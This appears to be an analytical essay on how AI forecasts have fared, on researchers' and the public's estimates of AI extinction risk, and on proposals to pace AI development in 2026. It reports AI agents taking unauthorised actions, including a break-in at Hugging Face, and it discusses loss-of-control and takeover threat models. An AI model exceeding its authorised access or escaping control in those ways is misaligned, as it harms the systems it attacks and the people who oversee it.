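In April 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. That didn't happen. NDTV's *AI Is Already "Smarter" Than Humans In Some Ways* reports that in June 2026 he said AI smarter than people in every way was probably no more than "a year or two away". On 31 August he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.

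Musk's deadline moved back 24 months in the 28 months between his first prediction and his last. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, calls the last one the same prediction with a later date, and writes that he twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars and got no reply. The last prediction is slightly more modest because it explicitly excludes physical work.

Dario Amodei's best-known miss dates from March 2025, when he said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as missed. But according to Anthropic's prospectus, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. If Amodei meant code at companies like his own, the forecast took at most 18 months to come true instead of six. That fits Todd's rule of thumb, which is to expect whatever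 company leaders promise in six months to take between six and 18. If he meant the world's code, the forecast is much harder to check.

The ledger, a website that grades prominent predictions about AI, had settled five of its 12 predictions by August 2026. It counted one as a success, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. The misses include Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete.

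One success in five is a poor record, but a list like this always makes optimists look bad at first, because it collects the boldest public claims and those with short deadlines can be checked first. A skeptic who said in 2024 that AGI was 30 years away won't be counted as wrong for a long time, unless AGI arrives sooner.

Companies' revenue forecasts can also be too high. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an October TechCrunch report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high as well. So forecasters underestimated revenue less consistently than test scores.

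The AI Futures Project has published unusually detailed reviews of its own forecasts. When Lifland and Kokotajlo compared *AI 2027* with the events of 2025, they found that measured progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. By August 2026 the project estimated the pace at 70–90% of the scenario's. At 65–90% of that pace, an event the scenario places two years after its publication would happen 27 to 37 months after publication.

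Todd considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, although people treated it as extreme when it came out. He also points out that it described the path its authors thought most likely, and that their median dates were later. Its revenue forecast was too low. In the scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, but Anthropic's actual annualised revenue that month was around $65 billion.

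Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. These forecasts are easy to overlook because nothing dramatic happened, but they are the ones most closely related to definitions of AGI based on paid work.

### From test scores to AGI

Someone who expected progress on FrontierMath to be slower than it was could well be making the same mistake about AGI. If people habitually add points when they should multiply, their long-range forecasts will also be too slow, probably by more.

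Forecasters have also expected some things to grow faster than they did. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, which Open Philanthropy also published, looked at forecasts from a competition with cash prizes. Forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, the number of publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. According to the analysis, nobody else had thoroughly checked the results, but Todd's review shows much the same split between benchmarks and the economy.

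A plausible reason is that researchers build tests from problems a computer can mark, and companies can train for these more easily than for work such as handling a dispute. Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often reach saturation within two years of release. That was already happening when hardly anyone thought AGI was close, so another saturated test is only modest evidence that AGI is close now.

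How much to correct a forecast therefore depends on what the forecaster means by AGI. People who underestimate how well AI will score on tests will probably put Metaculus's date for general AI too late. Test scores are a much poorer guide to the Forecasting Research Institute's date, which depends on whether AI can do desk jobs.

Correcting AGI forecasts by the record on test scores gives a much earlier date than correcting them by the record on economic effects. Todd's FrontierMath forecast allowed more than four years for a rise that took about 13 months, so the rise was roughly four times as fast as he expected. If the institute's experts are wrong about AGI by the same factor, the 24 years between their spring 2026 survey and 2050 become six, which moves the date to 2032. If they are as accurate about AGI as most forecasters were about GDP and jobs, the date stays at 2050. The record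 since 2025 doesn't show which correction is right, because nobody has yet seen test scores and economic effects converge.

The five misses in Todd's table are also less independent than they look, so they are not five separate demonstrations that forecasters underestimate the pace of progress. The same few model releases raised the scores on mathematics, programming and long tasks, and helped to bring in the revenue. A forecaster who wrongly expected the older, slower trend to return would have missed all five.

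Todd is also judging his own forecasts, and the result favors him. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of repeating company hype. His admission that he was too cautious strengthens that argument. However, he also reports his revenue forecast, which may turn out too high, and the institute wrote and published most of the panel questions he uses. Because the institute has good reason to defend its experts, its admission that they underestimated progress on tests is better evidence than his.

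## What technologists hope for and fear from AGI

Technologists disagree about when AGI will arrive, and many are unsure whether to look forward to it. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. In the next round, held in December 2024, the median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI will lead to human extinction or something about as bad.

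Many researchers have both hopes and fears about AGI. They disagree more about whether to slow AI development, speed it up, or treat AI like any other technology. Their answers depend partly on how soon they expect AGI, though people who expect it soon also reach opposite conclusions.

### How likely researchers think the worst outcome is

AI Impacts asks researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). This includes a future in which everybody survives but people permanently lose control. Portfolio reports that the mean answer in December 2024 was 18.3% and the median 10%. The mean is higher because some researchers give very high numbers. In 2023 the answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

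The median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, 14 months later, but answers shifted less than that suggests. People tend to give round numbers, so a median can stay at 5% until half of them answer 10% or more, and then jump. Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10% in 2023, depending on the wording. In 2024, with three wordings pooled, 51% gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

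Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and their answers also centered on about 10%. He thinks the models are probably repeating their training data, which includes published polls of experts. Researchers have read those polls too, so some of the researchers' answers may be less independent than they look.

### Why hope and alarm are not two camps

In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents expected good outcomes on balance, but 48% of those optimists, or about a third of all respondents, gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. AI Impacts concludes that there are few confident optimists or pessimists.

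A researcher can consistently be both optimistic about AGI and alarmed by it. For example, a researcher might give AGI a 60% chance of making life much better, a 30% chance of changing little or making things somewhat worse, and a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. That researcher would count as an optimist in the survey, but would also be right to be alarmed, because a 10% chance of catastrophe is a serious risk even when a good outcome is more likely.

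Technologists' hopes and fears both come from how capable AI might become. An AI that can plan experiments for a new medicine can also help somebody plan experiments for a new pathogen. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* reports that Steph Guerra, a biologist at RAND, is worried about the second use. People who doubt that AI will become that capable have less reason to hope or fear.

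Most researchers worry about other harms before extinction. Asked about the next 30 years, 83% of the 2024 respondents considered the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, a substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46% said it of powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which just 3% named existential risk as their main concern when answering an open-ended question. People can give a disaster a 10% chance and still worry more about harms that are already happening.

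### Catastrophe by a lower standard

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent study of nearer and smaller disasters. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk for the years 2025 to 2030. The study used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers.

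Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The experts then imagined that everyone made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

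| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with existing practices | With practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI that pursues the wrong goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

These numbers are high for a five-year period, but the financial threshold is low, since a single bad hurricane can do $100 billion of damage. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels of harm may not be equivalent across categories, and that experts may have pictured different routes to the same threshold.

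The risks overlap, so their probabilities can't be combined as if they were independent. For example, a cyberattack that uses an AI's dangerous capabilities could count under two headings. Treating 18 of the risks as independent, each with a 10% chance, would wrongly put the chance of at least one catastrophe at 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%, a figure the experts never gave.

Forecasting tournaments with a much higher threshold, about 800 million deaths, have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. For human extinction from AI this century, Saeri and colleagues cite a figure of roughly 3%, the experts' median in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The median among superforecasters, who had the best forecasting records, was below 0.4%, although they have since turned out to have underestimated AI progress.

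### Cures, science and abundance

Dario Amodei has written the most detailed case for hope. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he says AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, speed up economic growth and bring about "a renaissance of democracy and freedom". He has personal reasons to be impatient. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated 50 years ago.

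Amodei set out his reasoning in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*. A few important discoveries, such as ways of reading and editing genes, drive much of the progress in biology. Millions of copies of an AI as good as the best biologists could make such discoveries far more often. He guessed that this would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. He didn't expect a thousandfold speed-up, because cells and animals would still take just as long to grow.

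Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has similar hopes. He shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. In April 2025 he told the American television programme *60 Minutes* that AI might help to end disease within about a decade. Sam Altman's hopes, in a 2024 essay, included fixing the climate, founding a space colony and discovering "all of physics". *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) summarises Altman's view as a cycle in which AI speeds up science and helps to create better AI, which speeds up science further.

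But a treatment has to be tested in people, which takes years. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. An AI that found it instantly would cut the total by only a third, from 12 years to eight. Amodei argues that trials are often slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients and a long time to detect any benefit. A drug that clearly cured people, he argues, would get through faster. That is reasonable for an infection or a fast-growing cancer, but a trial of a drug meant to prevent dementia would still have to run long enough to see who develops it.

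Technologists who hope for AGI also say little about who would get the benefits. John Licato, a computer scientist at the University of South Florida, worries that the gains could go only to organisations that can pay for the most advanced models, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Altman would answer that everybody will have a "personal AGI", and the price of a given level of AI has fallen quickly. Lower prices will help people use AI, but they won't necessarily help programmers who lose their jobs to it.

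### Hope with a slower pace

In 2026, AI agents took a series of unauthorised actions. In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents broke into the code-sharing site Hugging Face in July. These incidents made the argument about safety much more urgent.

Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned of "a real risk" that automated research would push AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

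The employees asked for the means to slow down later, without saying that anybody should do it now, as Zvi points out in the blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. AFP's *'AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare'* (2026) went further, describing this as a call to help slow the release of the most advanced models. The narrow request probably explains why so many people signed. Amodei, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Shengjia Zhao of Meta all signed, Metz and Ghaffary reported for Bloomberg in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Altman didn't sign, but said in an interview published the same day that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

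By September Amodei wanted to slow down. He had thought a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. Models then couldn't act or deceive coherently, and he compared studying them for safety to doing psychology experiments on bacteria. He now argued that current models were capable enough to learn from.

He gave two reasons for changing course. AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could outrun efforts to control it. The other was the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with equally bad behaviour could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. (That would qualify as a catastrophe in the Delphi study.) He proposed three steps:

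- AI companies would give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added principles for legislation. One would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly better model to improve the next one. Amodei still rejected a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first.

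Some critics object to who is proposing a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing down. A company in the lead has an obvious interest in rules that keep it there. But a self-interested proposal can still be a good one, and Amodei has since asked for laws and government testing, which would take some of the decisions out of his hands.

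Others think the plan is far too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates how much each waiting period would delay two milestones.

| Waiting period | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 days, for the whole industry | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
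| 14 days, which Anthropic is trying out | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Anthropic has also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. All these estimates are very uncertain, and they come from a group whose model had just failed to predict the acceleration at Anthropic. But it seems right that a company loses little time if it delays one step while its researchers carry on with everything else.

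Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States negotiates a slowdown with China. He and Amodei mainly disagree about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks it would take many years. Zvi complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts his optimism without arguing for it. That is fair, though nobody has shown that making advanced AI safe would take many years either.

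### The people who expect disaster

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He wrote that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on keeping AI in line with human values, publicly supported him and put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes both men, but the summary above the article gives Hubinger's period as "this decade", which would end about six years sooner.

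Each risk estimate depends heavily on the period it covers and the conditions it assumes. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* lists further estimates by Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. The last column of the table spreads each risk evenly over its period.

| Person | Chance of extinction | Period | Condition | Implied chance per year |
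|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton (December 2024) | 10–20% | 30 years | None given | 0.4–0.7% |
| Evan Hubinger (September 2026) | More than 10% | 10 years | None given | More than 1% |
| Geoffrey Irving | About 50% | None given | None given | – |
| Marcus Williams (September 2026) | 70% | 3 years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown | 33% |

Hubinger's yearly risk is at least 1.4 times as high as Hinton's, although a headline might report both estimates as "10%". Williams's yearly risk is about 30 times Hubinger's minimum, but his figure assumes that nobody does anything about the problem.

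Hinton's main reason for concern is that there are very few cases of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. The best example he can think of is a baby controlling its mother. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, the safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

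Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further, as the title of their 2025 book makes clear: *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that:

1. Companies grow AI systems through training and don't understand the result, as they would if they had designed it piece by piece.
2. Training therefore gives a system drives that nobody chose, even if it behaves well while it is weak.
3. A system much smarter than people could pursue those drives in spite of them, and would find their resources useful.
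4. People won't get a second attempt, because the first failure kills them.

The argument is coherent, but it doesn't justify near certainty. If each step had an independent 80% chance of being right, all four would hold with a probability of 0.8⁴, or 41%. That would still be an excellent reason not to build the machine, but to be 95% sure of the conclusion, a person would need to be almost 99% sure of every step. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the steps aren't independent, and that many different failures lead to the same end. This strengthens their case, but it doesn't bring the rest of us anywhere near 95%.

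Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, argues that people often discuss extinction without quantifiable evidence. She is right that nobody has measured Hubinger's 10%. In her view, concrete technical dangers, such as using AI models to run nuclear systems, need rigorous evaluation.

Waiting to measure how often AI causes extinction won't work, because extinction can happen only once. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) responds to people who dismiss the danger by citing a 2023 statement, which says in part, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it. Their signatures don't show that any particular estimate of the risk is right, but they make it hard to dismiss the concern as fringe.

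Some fears are about people rather than machines. Bengio says the United States and China are fighting for dominance, as are companies, and he wants to slow the most advanced AI so that society can prepare. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimate that if AI progress is rapid, there is a roughly 25% chance that two more of the world's largest democracies will slide into authoritarianism by 2040. Without assuming rapid progress, the median forecast was for roughly no change in the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies.

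### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the hopeful and the alarmed are both wrong to expect sudden change. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people kept control of them. They think the slowest step in adopting AI is getting people to change how they work, especially in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can kill. A sudden leap in what AI can do in the laboratory therefore won't produce one in the economy.

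Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power. Even an extremely capable system has no bank account, legal authority or control of a power station unless somebody provides them. Societies already use audits, access controls and laws to limit what powerful actors can do, without first perfecting anyone's values. They would rather work on resilience, such as better computer security, than on keeping advanced AI in few hands, because they think restricting it would concentrate power and leave everyone more exposed when the restrictions failed.

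In the WIRED interviews that Mediafax summarises, Kapoor expects AI to give attackers a temporary advantage over computer security specialists in the next few years, because the specialists will need time to adapt.

Yann LeCun rejects the fear for another reason. He thinks people confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate, which humans have because they evolved as social animals. In his view, a machine would have such a wish only if engineers put it there, and he expects future systems to have goals and guardrails that people design. But current systems learn much of their behaviour in training, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares worry about them. LeCun can reply that these systems are a dead end, but that is less reassuring if companies keep making them more capable for another ten years.

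The best evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor comes from inside the AI companies. Hospitals may take 20 years to adopt AI, but a company that uses it to build better AI doesn't have to wait for them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke in, so they didn't need society to give them power either. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach can accommodate the attack, since weak isolation and late detection are familiar failures that engineers know how to fix. Economic effects have also arrived about as slowly as they would predict. Their position looks strong on jobs and growth, but weaker on what might happen in a laboratory before anybody outside knows about it.

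### How a near date changes the argument

People who expect AGI in 2028 have to decide now whether to support a pause, though the near date doesn't settle what they should do. If they expected it in 2060, they could support safety research and leave the question of a pause to the next generation of politicians.

If AGI is near, people who fear losing control want more time to fix the problem, while people who mainly fear a rival think the contest is almost over and any delay could lose it. President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Both governments apparently think the AI contest is worth winning, which makes it harder for either to wait.

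Amodei tries to satisfy both concerns by slowing down without losing the lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* notes that he also wants to restrict sales of advanced chips to China and protect models better against theft. The plan works only if the time needed for safety is shorter than America's lead. With an 18-month lead, the United States can slow down alone if safety takes one year, but, as Lifland says, it needs a deal with China if safety takes five. People who agree on when AGI will arrive can therefore still disagree about a pause, because they disagree about how long safety will take and how long the lead is.

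The hope of cures seems to be an argument for speed, since every year of delay costs lives. But some simple arithmetic points the other way. Suppose AGI would eventually prevent 20 million deaths a year, and that slowing down delays this by one year. With about eight billion people alive, the delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

20 million / 8 billion = 0.25 percentage points.

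For someone who puts the risk at 10%, that is a small improvement to require. The 20 million figure is invented, and the calculation leaves out future generations and the other benefits of AGI. It also assumes that a delay reduces the risk, which people who prefer to speed up often deny. If a more reckless developer used the year to catch up, the delay could both lead to deaths and increase the risk.

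In December 2024, researchers were evenly split on what worldwide pace of development would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, nearly 40% of the 103 respondents wanted to slow the most powerful models, and another 15.7% wanted a temporary pause. Opinion has probably shifted towards caution, but the two polls used different questions, and Cybernews ran its poll a month after Coxon's resignation.

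### What the public thinks

Ordinary Americans sound more worried than the researchers. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53% said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same poll, 63% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to become too advanced for people to control.

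These numbers don't mean that the public puts the risk at 53%. "Somewhat likely" might mean 60% to one person and 15% to another, and a researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance would have trouble choosing an answer. The survey also found hope as well as fear, since 85% of respondents who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

After the warnings of September 2026, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) again reported that most Americans fear AI. The 63% is directly comparable with the 53% of a year earlier only if the pollsters used the same wording, because many more people will accept that AI *could* end humanity than that it probably will.

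Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go well beyond Amodei's proposals. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

The public is far less hopeful than the experts. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The two groups were much closer on regulation, with 58% of the public and 56% of the experts worrying more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far.
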